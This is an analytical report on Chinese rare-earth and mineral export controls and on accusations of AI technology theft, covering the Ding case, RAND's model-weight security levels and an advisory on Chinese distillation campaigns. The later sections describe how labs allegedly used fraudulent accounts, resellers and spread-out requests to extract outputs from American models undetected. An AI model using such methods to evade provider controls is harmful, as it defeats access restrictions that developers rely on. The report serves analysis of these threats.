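China announced its broadest controls yet on 9 October 2025. It had required licences for seven rare earths since April, including dysprosium and terbium, which keep magnets strong when they get hot. The new rules went further in several ways:

- They added five more elements: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium.
- They covered equipment for milling, separating and refining rare earths, as an IEA commentary described, and the technology for doing it.
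- They required a Chinese licence even for trade between two foreign countries, if the product was on MOFCOM's list and Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value, or if its maker had used Chinese processing technology.
- Separate notices covered battery materials, graphite anodes and some industrial diamonds.

MOFCOM would have reviewed licence applications case by case if they involved making chips at 14 nanometres or below, or AI with potential military uses. This is the closest Beijing has come to a mineral control aimed at AI hardware. MOFCOM also used an American method, claiming the same power over a Japanese magnet containing Chinese dysprosium as BIS has over Taiwanese chips.

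The foreign-made rule never had a real test because, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October package for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April 2025 licensing requirements are still in force. So the October rules, if they returned, would add to a system of controls that MOFCOM already runs.

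Estimates of the possible damage differ enormously, partly because they cover different minerals and measure different things. The IEA calculates that the full October rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. USGS estimated in November 2024 that a total ban on gallium and germanium would cost the United States about $3.4 billion in GDP, or roughly 0.01%. The IEA figure is the value of everything that factories outside China make with rare earths, and they would lose all of it only if China refused every licence and nobody found another source. The USGS figure comes from a model in which companies adapt. To estimate what a control would cost, a forecaster should start from a figure like the USGS one and treat one like the IEA's as an upper limit.

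### Company lists and inquiries

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. China replied two weeks later with two lists. MOFCOM banned dual-use exports to ten American companies, and the finance ministry told government buyers not to purchase products made by 46, including Lockheed Martin and the drone maker Shield AI. MOFCOM (2026) called all of them "military-related enterprises". The export ban also applies to anyone in a third country who passes dual-use goods from China on to the ten companies, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026).

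Eight of the ten companies make drones, vehicles, electronics and other equipment, much of it for the armed forces. The other two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are supposed to end US dependence on Chinese magnets. Analysts disagree about how much the listing hurts them. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, doubted that either relies on Chinese inputs. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* predicted delays and higher costs.

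Trivium China is probably right for now, but that could change in January. A new magnet industry's greatest shortage is equipment. For one key step in making heat-resistant magnets, the IEA finds only one equipment supplier outside China, and its prices are reportedly more than ten times Chinese prices. The June listing bans only dual-use items, and China has suspended the rule that classified rare earth processing equipment as dual-use. If the October controls return, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth would probably lose access to that equipment as well.

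The procurement ban is even weaker. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that it exempts American-funded companies operating in China and concentrates on defence, where the two countries hardly trade. Beijing chose not to name American chip designers, cloud companies or AI labs in return for Alibaba.

The measures of 5 August 2026 were wider but also avoided the most painful targets. They answered a series of limits on Chinese equipment by the US Federal Communications Commission. In the account of China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026), China did four things:

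- It banned six American organisations from dealings with anyone in China, because they had supported US sanctions over Xinjiang.
- It began to review every export of drones, key drone parts and related technology to the United States individually.
- It opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers.
- It suspended follow-up factory inspections by American certification agencies.

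MOFCOM described the package as "overall restrained". The drone controls could hurt American drone makers that buy Chinese motors and batteries. None of the measures covered minerals or AI chips.

American chip companies have more to fear from Chinese regulators than from such lists. China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024 over its purchase of the networking company Mellanox, and said in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the law. It opened a case against Qualcomm the next month. MOFCOM also began an anti-dumping investigation into American analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and voltage. A company that breaks the antitrust law can face a fine of 1% to 10% of a year's sales, and Qualcomm paid 6.1 billion yuan in a 2015 case. Regulators can also do damage without a fine, as in 2023, when Intel gave up buying the Israeli chipmaker Tower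 because Chinese approval never came.

The White House said in November 2025 that Beijing had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of the trade truce. Beijing can easily open new ones, which makes them useful in bargaining. But they don't reduce the supply of chips to American data centres, so they work only if a company with large Chinese sales, such as Qualcomm, lobbies Washington for relief. Nvidia's sales in China have already collapsed, partly because Beijing refused its chips, so it has become a poor target.

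### Nexperia and ordinary chips

China's most effective use of chips as leverage involved some of the simplest ones, made by Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. They are diodes, transistors and similar parts, many of which cost a few cents, and almost every car contains some. Nexperia's European factories produce the silicon wafers, and a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, packages about 70% of the finished chips.

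On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted company, such as Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared losing technology and production to China. MOFCOM stopped exports from Nexperia's Dongguan plant on 4 October. By the end of the month Honda had halted a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers were warning of shortages.

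Both governments then backed down in November. China began to exempt chips for civilian customers, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on the 19th. Supply remained unreliable because Nexperia's head office, in a dispute with its Chinese unit, had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan.

Cheap parts had this effect because carmakers keep small stocks and need months to test a replacement. AI servers also contain plenty of simple chips, but a server maker can pay fifty times the usual price for a five-cent part with little effect on its costs. The Nexperia case is also unusual because the plant was already in China and Beijing was responding to a Dutch decision. It is good evidence of how fast a carmaker runs out of parts, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would do after an American rule on AI chips.

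### What the controls did to trade

The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony gives the clearest before-and-after comparison, because it was in force from December 2024 until November 2025. The table shows American imports from all countries, and its germanium figures come from *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

| | US imports, 2024 | US imports, 2025 | Average price, 2024 | Average price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
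| Gallium metal | 11,000 kg | 25,000 kg | $439 per kg | $580 per kg |
| Germanium metal | 21,000 kg | 7,000 kg | $1,991 per kg | $4,100 per kg |
| Germanium dioxide | 11,000 kg | 17,000 kg | $1,281 per kg | $2,500 per kg |
| Antimony oxide | 24,000 tonnes | 39,000 tonnes | $10.24 per lb (metal) | $25 per lb (metal) |

Only germanium metal became scarce in the way China intended with its ban. Imports of the other three materials rose, as companies bought through other countries and built up stocks. Some of the rise in germanium dioxide imports had nothing to do with China, since buyers were also hurrying to import from Canada before possible American tariffs.

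Much of the antimony was probably Chinese. Reuters reported in July 2025 that the United States had imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico between December and April, more than in almost all of the previous three years combined. MOFCOM's ban had forbidden transfers through third countries from the start, so the difficulty was in enforcing it.

The ban helped raise the prices of these materials. At 2025 volumes and prices, the added cost over 2024 was about $3.5 million for gallium, $35 million for the two forms of germanium and $1.4 billion for antimony. The ban wasn't the only cause, so these figures show only the rough size of its effect. Antimony, which had by far the largest increase, is used in flame retardants and ammunition and has the least to do with AI of the three.

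China's worldwide exports of germanium metal also fell, from about 36,700 kg in the first nine months of 2023 to 7,500 kg in the same months of 2025. Requiring licences for exports to all countries reduced supply more reliably than banning exports to one. By contrast, Chinese exports of the purified graphite used in batteries rose by 29% over the first nine months of 2025, and Washington's preliminary anti-dumping duty of 93.5% was a larger obstacle for American buyers than China's export controls.

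The rare earth licensing rules of April 2025 caused the sharpest shock. China's magnet exports in May were down 74% from a year earlier, to about 1,200 tonnes, of which only 46 went to the United States. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. MOFCOM then began to approve more licences, and exports recovered over the summer.

Shipments never fully returned to normal. China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026, but *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) found that they were flowing freely to most countries and slowly to the United States. American buyers received 512 tonnes in August 2026, 13% less than a year before, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). That was still eleven times the low point of May 2025. "China is restricting magnets" could describe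 both months, but it would be a mistake to expect similar results from them.

China has put stronger pressure on Japan since January 2026, in a separate dispute. China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that Japan's August imports were down from a year earlier by 17% for magnets, 48% for rare earth compounds and 95% for raw tungsten. Monthly figures vary widely, however, and magnet imports had been down 52% in July.

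The licences have split the market. In spring 2026, dysprosium, terbium and gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. Johnston (2026) reports in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that dysprosium oxide for export from China even became slightly cheaper in 2025, falling from $257 to $239 per kg. Judging the controls by Chinese prices alone would therefore miss their effect.

### A gallium shortage in months

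The time until a shortage starts can be worked out from a few public numbers:

months of cover = stocks ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply from elsewhere)

Gallium is a good example because it matters for chips and China makes nearly all of it. Schnebele estimates that the United States used 19,000 kg in 2025, or 1,583 kg a month, and that the companies using it held 3,400 kg in stock. If every other source stopped, those stocks would last 2.1 months (3,400 ÷ 1,583).

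Supply from elsewhere consists of leakage and new supply. Leakage is the share of American use that buyers could still cover through third countries and recycled scrap. New supply is gallium from refineries that aren't running today. The table uses 7,000 kg a year for new supply because Japan has that much unused capacity. This figure is generous, since Japanese companies need gallium too.

| Leakage | No new supply within a year | New supply from the start of month 4 | New supply from the first day |
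|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 months | 2.1 months | 3.4 months |
| 25% | 2.9 months | 2.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 50% | 4.3 months | 7.9 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 8.6 months | No shortage | No shortage |

With leakage of 50%, for instance, the country is 792 kg short each month. After three months, its stock is down to 1,025 kg. The new supply then cuts the shortfall to 208 kg a month, so the remaining stock lasts another 4.9 months.

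New refineries only help if they open before stocks run out. A plant that takes a year to start won't delay the shortage unless leakage is above 82%. Announcements of new projects, such as the demonstration plant the Pentagon is funding in Louisiana, are therefore weak evidence that the next ban will fail, but they are a good reason to expect a ban in 2030 to have less effect.

Leakage matters most, and the record suggests it would be high. The United States imported 25,000 kg of gallium in 2025, about 130% of what it used that year, and most of it arrived while China's export ban was in force. To cause a shortage, China would have to stop Canadian, Japanese and German refiners from reselling gallium, which it could do only by cutting their supplies too. That would extend its dispute with Washington to several other governments.

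The size of the stocks is also uncertain. Imports exceeded use by 6,000 kg in 2025, yet reported stocks didn't grow. If traders or the government hold that metal, stocks would last 5.9 months without any leakage, rather than 2.1. A bigger government reserve would extend that further. The IEA estimates that stockpiling its 11 riskiest materials would cost all countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year, and Washington has begun a stockpile called Project Vault.

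Even a real shortage wouldn't affect every user equally. The United States imported about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025. A company with a delayed data centre worth billions can outbid almost anyone for a few hundred kilograms, so the shortage would fall on buyers with thinner margins. Weapons makers can pay high prices too, but Schnebele reports that many defence systems have no effective substitute for gallium chips.

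### Limits on the pressure

The most common objection to China's strategy is that it encourages other countries to develop competing supplies. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, although they have paid out far less. The Pentagon lent $150 million for a plant to separate heavy rare earths at MP Materials' mine in California. Rare earth refining did not become more concentrated in a single country in 2025, unlike the refining of most other minerals.

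Building rival supply will be slow and expensive. The IEA finds that refineries outside the dominant country cost between 20% and 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Based on IEA figures, plants outside China could make magnets containing about 18,000 tonnes of rare earths a year by 2035 if companies complete every announced project. Such magnets are about 30% rare earth by weight, so this would be roughly 60,000 tonnes of magnets, about as much as China exported in 2024. Demand will have grown by then and some projects will fail, but China's hold over magnets is still likely to be much weaker in 2035 than today. It is likely to change little before 2028.

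Beijing can also sell minerals cheaply enough to bankrupt its rivals. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all stopped making primary gallium between 2013 and 2016. The United States has responded by guaranteeing prices. The Pentagon, for example, has promised MP Materials at least $110 per kg for its main magnet metals. Such guarantees should make this tactic less effective against the companies that receive them.

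The damage to Chinese exporters is a weaker objection. They lost sales in the spring of 2025, but a year later magnet exports set a record, and licensed exporters could sell abroad at several times the domestic price.

The best argument for the strategy is the concession it helped win in the truce of November 2025, when Washington suspended for a year the ownership rule that had affected Wingtech. The rule would have extended American restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Tariffs and port fees were also part of the deal, so pressure over minerals doesn't fully explain the concession, but it is hard to explain without that pressure.

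Stan describes an unwritten bargain since then, in which China keeps minerals flowing and Washington holds off on new technology restrictions. The bargain has not held completely, since the Commerce Department issued its remote-access rule in November 2026. Eight days later, MOFCOM still extended the suspension of its gallium ban. Mineral pressure has made it harder for Washington to impose restrictions, but it hasn't enabled Beijing to block them.

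### Data centres, cars and weapons

A complete halt to Chinese rare earth exports would affect data centres mainly through disk drives, cooling fans, optical parts and, after a longer delay, new chipmaking machines. Most of these goods come from Asian suppliers with their own stocks, and rare earths make up a tiny part of the goods' cost. Some components could plausibly be delayed by a few weeks, but a halt to AI training is implausible because chips that are already running need no new minerals.

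Cars are much more exposed. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, and the IEA calculates that tripling their price would raise the car's cost by only 0.1%. But a carmaker that lacks one magnet can't finish the car, whatever it is willing to pay. Shortages stop production within weeks, in places with many workers and voters.

China's ban on supplying American military users has been in force since December 2024, so part of the damage to defence is already happening and Beijing can't use it as a new threat. It can still tighten supplies to the civilian companies that sell parts to arms makers. The effects would be slow and mostly secret, which makes them serious for military planners but less useful to Beijing in a negotiation with a deadline.

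Suppose that the October 2025 rules took full effect and MOFCOM refused most American applications for three months. There is perhaps an 85% chance that at least one carmaker would stop a plant and blame the shortage, but only about a 10% chance that a large American AI company would publicly blame it for delaying a data centre by a month or more. Beijing's leverage over AI therefore comes mostly from its effect on carmakers, which would press the White House for a deal if they had to stop work. Beijing's demands in return could include relief from chip controls.

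## Weighing the evidence of espionage and model copying

China can also narrow the American lead by taking technology from American companies, and US officials accuse Chinese hackers, engineers and AI labs of doing so. Some of these accusations are well supported. A former Google engineer stole secrets about the company's AI supercomputers, and Chinese labs almost certainly used disguised accounts to train on the answers of American models. China is not publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The evidence that copying happened is much stronger than the evidence that the Chinese state directed any of it.

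### Four acts that need different evidence

Politicians and journalists use "AI theft" for four different acts:

| Act | Who stands accused | What it breaks | Strongest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State hacking | Groups that security firms tie to China | Computer-crime law | Technical reports on break-ins at chip companies |
| Theft by employees | Individual engineers, sometimes their new employers | Trade-secret law and employment contracts | The conviction of Linwei Ding, formerly of Google |
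| Theft of model weights | Nobody, in public | Trade-secret and computer-crime law | None |
| Distillation through disguised access | Six Chinese AI companies | Terms of use, perhaps fraud law | Account records described by Anthropic |

Distillation is the hardest to judge, because the technique is legal and common. American labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The complaint is about how Chinese labs get the outputs they train on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the company doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese lab that uses Claude through a false identity therefore breaks Anthropic's terms even before it trains a model on the outputs.

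Breaking a website's terms is mainly a contract matter. Trade-secret law fits distillation poorly because a company can hardly call its model's answers secret when it sends similar ones to millions of customers, though the hidden reasoning behind them might qualify. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in Fortune in June that American export controls didn't cover large-scale distillation either.

### Hacking by state-linked groups

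The most direct public report of an attack on a leading AI lab came in October 2024, when OpenAI said that a group it suspected of being based in China had sent malicious emails to its employees and failed. Even this case is only suggestive, because a group based in China doesn't necessarily work for the government.

Hackers have had more success against chip companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft reported that hackers had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over two years, looking for source code and chip designs. CyCraft linked the hackers to mainland China partly by their language and working hours. Hackers can fake such clues, but they are better evidence than a motive alone.

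International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) describes Google's finding that Chinese hackers have begun to run AI inside networks they have broken into, which helps them stay hidden. This technique makes future attacks on AI labs more dangerous, but its use isn't evidence of past theft from any lab.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The government counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The files described the hardware and software, including Google's own AI chips, that let thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the descriptions of the case mention model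 weights.

Ding was also working with two Chinese start-ups. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one in June 2022 and was running his own company by early 2023. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai.

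In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. It carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with ten for ordinary trade-secret theft.

On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The problem was that prosecutors had told the jury the theft ended in April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and October. He downloaded the files to his laptop in December 2023, when this intention would have been easier to show,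 but the judge thought prosecutors had never presented that download to the jury as a theft, Courthouse News reported.

Before this ruling, Chhabria had refused to dismiss the espionage charges because the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore had less to prove than that Beijing ordered the theft, and they still failed. But the judge ruled only on what they had proved about Ding's state of mind, and a Chinese state body could still have benefited from the files. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which hardly suggests a professional intelligence operation.

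The judge later sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his remaining convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Many older articles still describe him as a convicted spy, but as of December 2026 his only standing convictions are for trade-secret theft.

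### Other cases over chips and trade secrets

Courts have also dealt with theft of technology for memory chips, where China's shortage is most severe. In February 2025 a Seoul court convicted a former Samsung manager of leaking memory technology to the Chinese company CXMT and initially sentenced him to seven years. CXMT now makes the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei needs, so such leaks may help China more than anything Ding took.

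In 2018 American prosecutors charged another Chinese memory maker, the state-backed Fujian Jinhua, and its Taiwanese partner UMC with stealing designs from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020 and paid $60 million. A judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024 for lack of evidence. By then the company had already lost its chance to compete in memory chips, because the Commerce Department had cut it off from American equipment before the indictment.

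Cases outside AI give an idea of how hard it is to prove a state role:

- In 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal aviation secrets. A judge sentenced him to 20 years. This is what proof of state direction looks like.
- In 2024 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit (2024), upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage, over turbine technology from General Electric.
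- In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against the state-owned Pangang Group after 15 years and gave up the right to bring it again. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* remarks that criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result. A related prosecution had sent an American businessman, Walter Liew, to prison for 15 years.

Prosecutors have much more success against a person they can arrest and question than against a Chinese company whose managers and records stay in China. A shortage of convictions against Chinese companies is therefore only weak evidence that those companies are innocent.

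### The October 2026 sanctions

The US government can also punish a company without going to court. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The State Department found that Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets. The other four were the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. ABC News reported that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a share of the company.

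The evidence against Zhisuan is fairly strong, because its founder was convicted of the theft and told investors what he could build with Google's technology. The published case against MiraclePlus is weaker, because its stake in Zhisuan shows that the incubator could have profited but not that its managers knew about the files.

The penalties in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) freeze the entities' property under American jurisdiction and ban nearly all transactions with them, except imports of goods. Americans may not buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt. At least two of the entities are funds that invest in yuan, so the practical damage is probably modest.

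China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with the so-called 'stealing of trade secrets'". This defends China's AI industry as a whole but does not address Ding's files. The ministry's claim could be true even if Ding stole supercomputer designs, since one engineer's theft explains very little about how good Chinese models are.

### Has China stolen frontier weights?

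By early December 2026 no government, company or court was publicly known to have accused China of stealing the weights of a frontier model. The fictional scenario AI 2027 describes such a theft. The known leaks happened after developers had shared their models with outsiders. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023 after Meta had shared it with researchers, and in 2024 a model from the French company Mistral was leaked by an employee of a customer that had received it early.

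A lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A thief would keep quiet, and a victim might not notice or might not want to tell anyone. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum, and the public learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in July 2024. OpenAI believed the intruder was a private individual and had not reached the systems that hold its models.

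A state would have good reasons to try to steal a frontier model's weights. With them, it could use the model without the owner's restrictions, study it, and generate as much training data from it as its chips allow. China would still need compute to run the model for many users, and a stolen model loses value quickly because better models appear every few months.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of model theft, identifies 38 kinds of attack, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware as well as hacking. It defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop. The third should stop criminal gangs and insiders, the fourth most operations by leading state hackers, and the fifth even those hackers' highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no company could reach the fifth level soon without help from national security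 agencies.

The study shows how weights could be vulnerable, but it isn't evidence that China or anyone else has taken them. There is perhaps a 5% to 10% chance that, by the end of 2027, the US government or a leading lab will publicly accuse China of stealing frontier weights. A theft that stays secret could be more likely, but a forecast about it would be almost impossible to score.

### The joint advisory on distillation

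The broadest official accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the NSA (America's electronic spy agency), CISA (its civilian cyber-defence agency) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

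According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through resellers and intermediaries that hid who was asking, and spread their requests widely so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. The companies allegedly sought coding skills, step-by-step reasoning and the ability to act as agents. The agencies also claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this, and that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development.

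#### The dates for DeepSeek

The agencies write that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used twelve American models to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the twelve did not exist yet:

| American model on the list | Release | First DeepSeek release that could realistically have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
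| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

At most three of the twelve models came out before R1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 can't have helped train any model called R1, because both came out after DeepSeek last updated R1 in May 2025. Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the agencies' "mid-2025" cutoff.

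The agencies probably mean later versions in the V3 series and have combined evidence from a longer period under two familiar names. If so, the accusation could be true. But it can't support the popular claim that DeepSeek used copying to build R1, the model that shook stock markets in January 2025, because only older models such as GPT-4o were available to copy when R1 was developed.

Some of the other entries have similar problems. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so they must mean an update to M2. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Training on that model's outputs probably breaks no rule, and a company would have no need to hide it.

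The agencies' allegation that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its newest model, Kimi K3, is more plausible. Moonshot published comparisons with Fable 5 when it released K3 in July 2026, so Fable 5 was available in time for at least the last stage of training.

The advisory still has value despite these errors, because the agencies can see classified intelligence and private company records, and their general finding matches what several American labs have reported. But forecasters should put more trust in its claim that the six companies distilled American models than in any particular claim about which American model was distilled into which Chinese one.

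### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter dated 10 June, which Reuters saw, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of having another 28.8 million, or about 640,000 a day, through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

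| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it reportedly wanted | Public evidence linking it to the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Account data traced to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Coding, computer use, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Coding, tool use | Account data, and timing that matched its product plans |
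| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Coding, long tasks | Anthropic's letter |

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) adds the two disclosures together to get at least 44.8 million exchanges. Eric Schmidt founded SCSP, a think tank, after chairing the commission that called for tighter chip controls. SCSP warns that the disclosures are companies' allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts.

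The most convincing detail is that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of Anthropic releasing it during the campaign. Accounts that switch together and concentrate on the same few skills probably have a common owner, although ordinary customers also try new models. The switch is also the fastest documented Chinese response to an American advance in AI. It needed no decision by the Chinese government, and Chinese labs will probably respond similarly to almost every major American release they can access.

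The size of the numbers is less informative because the intermediaries mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic had to judge which requests came from the labs. Some of the traffic may also have been ordinary work. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development, and a single programming job can take dozens of exchanges. Using Claude to fix a bug breaks Anthropic's regional rules but does not train MiniMax's models.

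Anthropic also has an interest in its claims being believed, since it competes with these companies, supports chip export controls, and argues that distillation explains part of China's apparent success despite the controls. Its account is still fairly credible because it gives company names, dates and numbers that the accused could challenge, and because other American labs have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits.

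### How much data is that?

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. If "billions of tokens" means 10 billion, the copied data would equal 10 billion ÷ 14.8 trillion, or about 0.07% of that total. The share is small under other assumptions too. Each exchange in this table contains 2,000 tokens of output, which is a guess:

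| Amount | Tokens | Compared with V3's pretraining data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| An illustrative reading of "billions" | 10 billion | 0.07% |
| All four companies' 45 million exchanges | 90 billion | 0.6% |

The copying matters more after pretraining, when developers train a model on a much smaller set of examples that show it how to follow instructions, reason and use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in the main stage of this training for R1. If each example had 5,000 tokens, the set would total 4 billion tokens, and 10 billion copied tokens would be two and a half times that size.

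Copied answers can also help in ways that a token count doesn't measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from a score for each attempt. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides such scores. Each grade may take only a few tokens but can affect what the model learns from a much longer answer. Labs also asked Claude for new training tasks, and skilled people would need a long time to write tens of thousands of good ones.

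The material is also cheap. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million output tokens, 10 billion tokens cost $150,000. A higher price would do little to stop a large lab, so American companies have to rely on recognising the accounts. Another difficulty, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026), is that labs can buy conversations that other people have already had with American models.

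### How much distillation helps

In studies, the gains from training a model on another model's answers range from dramatic to almost none, depending mostly on the skill and on the student model's existing knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the imitations, but tests showed that the models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style and improved little on tasks their training examples didn't cover.

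Records of step-by-step reasoning teach more than plain answers do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model from Meta on reasoning from three American models. The table gives the share of problems it then solved:

| Training | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini | 51.8% | 12.1% |
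| Reasoning from Claude | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Adding reasoning to the training questions and answers made the small model's score much higher on GSM8K, the easier test, but raised it by only one to five points on the harder one. Even the GSM8K gain overstates what the model learned from its teachers. Meta's own tuned version of the same model scored about 78% on that test, so much of the ability was already there and the model needed to learn how to use it.

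The study also found that summaries of the reasoning still help a student, though less than the full text. American companies often show users only summaries, which probably slows copying without stopping it.

The strongest model isn't always the best one to distill from. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work in which small models struggled to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones. It measures this mismatch by giving a student model part of a correct solution and counting how often the student can finish it. A student that can't will probably learn little from that solution. This should limit distillation less for companies like Moonshot, whose own models are very large, than for a small lab.

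DeepSeek's own work provides the best evidence of how much a capable model can gain from distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. In January 2025 it used R1's outputs to train a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which then solved 73% of the problems in a leading American mathematics contest. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, without R1's outputs, solved 47%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheaper and more effective for small models, but that advancing the frontier still requires stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

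### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, but that doesn't follow. A company may put a lot of work into collecting data that improves its model only slightly, and neither the number of requests nor the skill used to hide them shows how much the model improved.

There is good evidence that the original R1 did not learn to reason by copying OpenAI's models. DeepSeek first built R1-Zero, which learned to reason by attempting problems with checkable answers, without seeing worked examples at this stage. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 16% to 71%. OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its leading reasoning model at the time, so DeepSeek had little to copy. DeepSeek later told reviewers for Nature that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs,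 though web pages in the pretraining data for V3, R1's base model, may have contained some.

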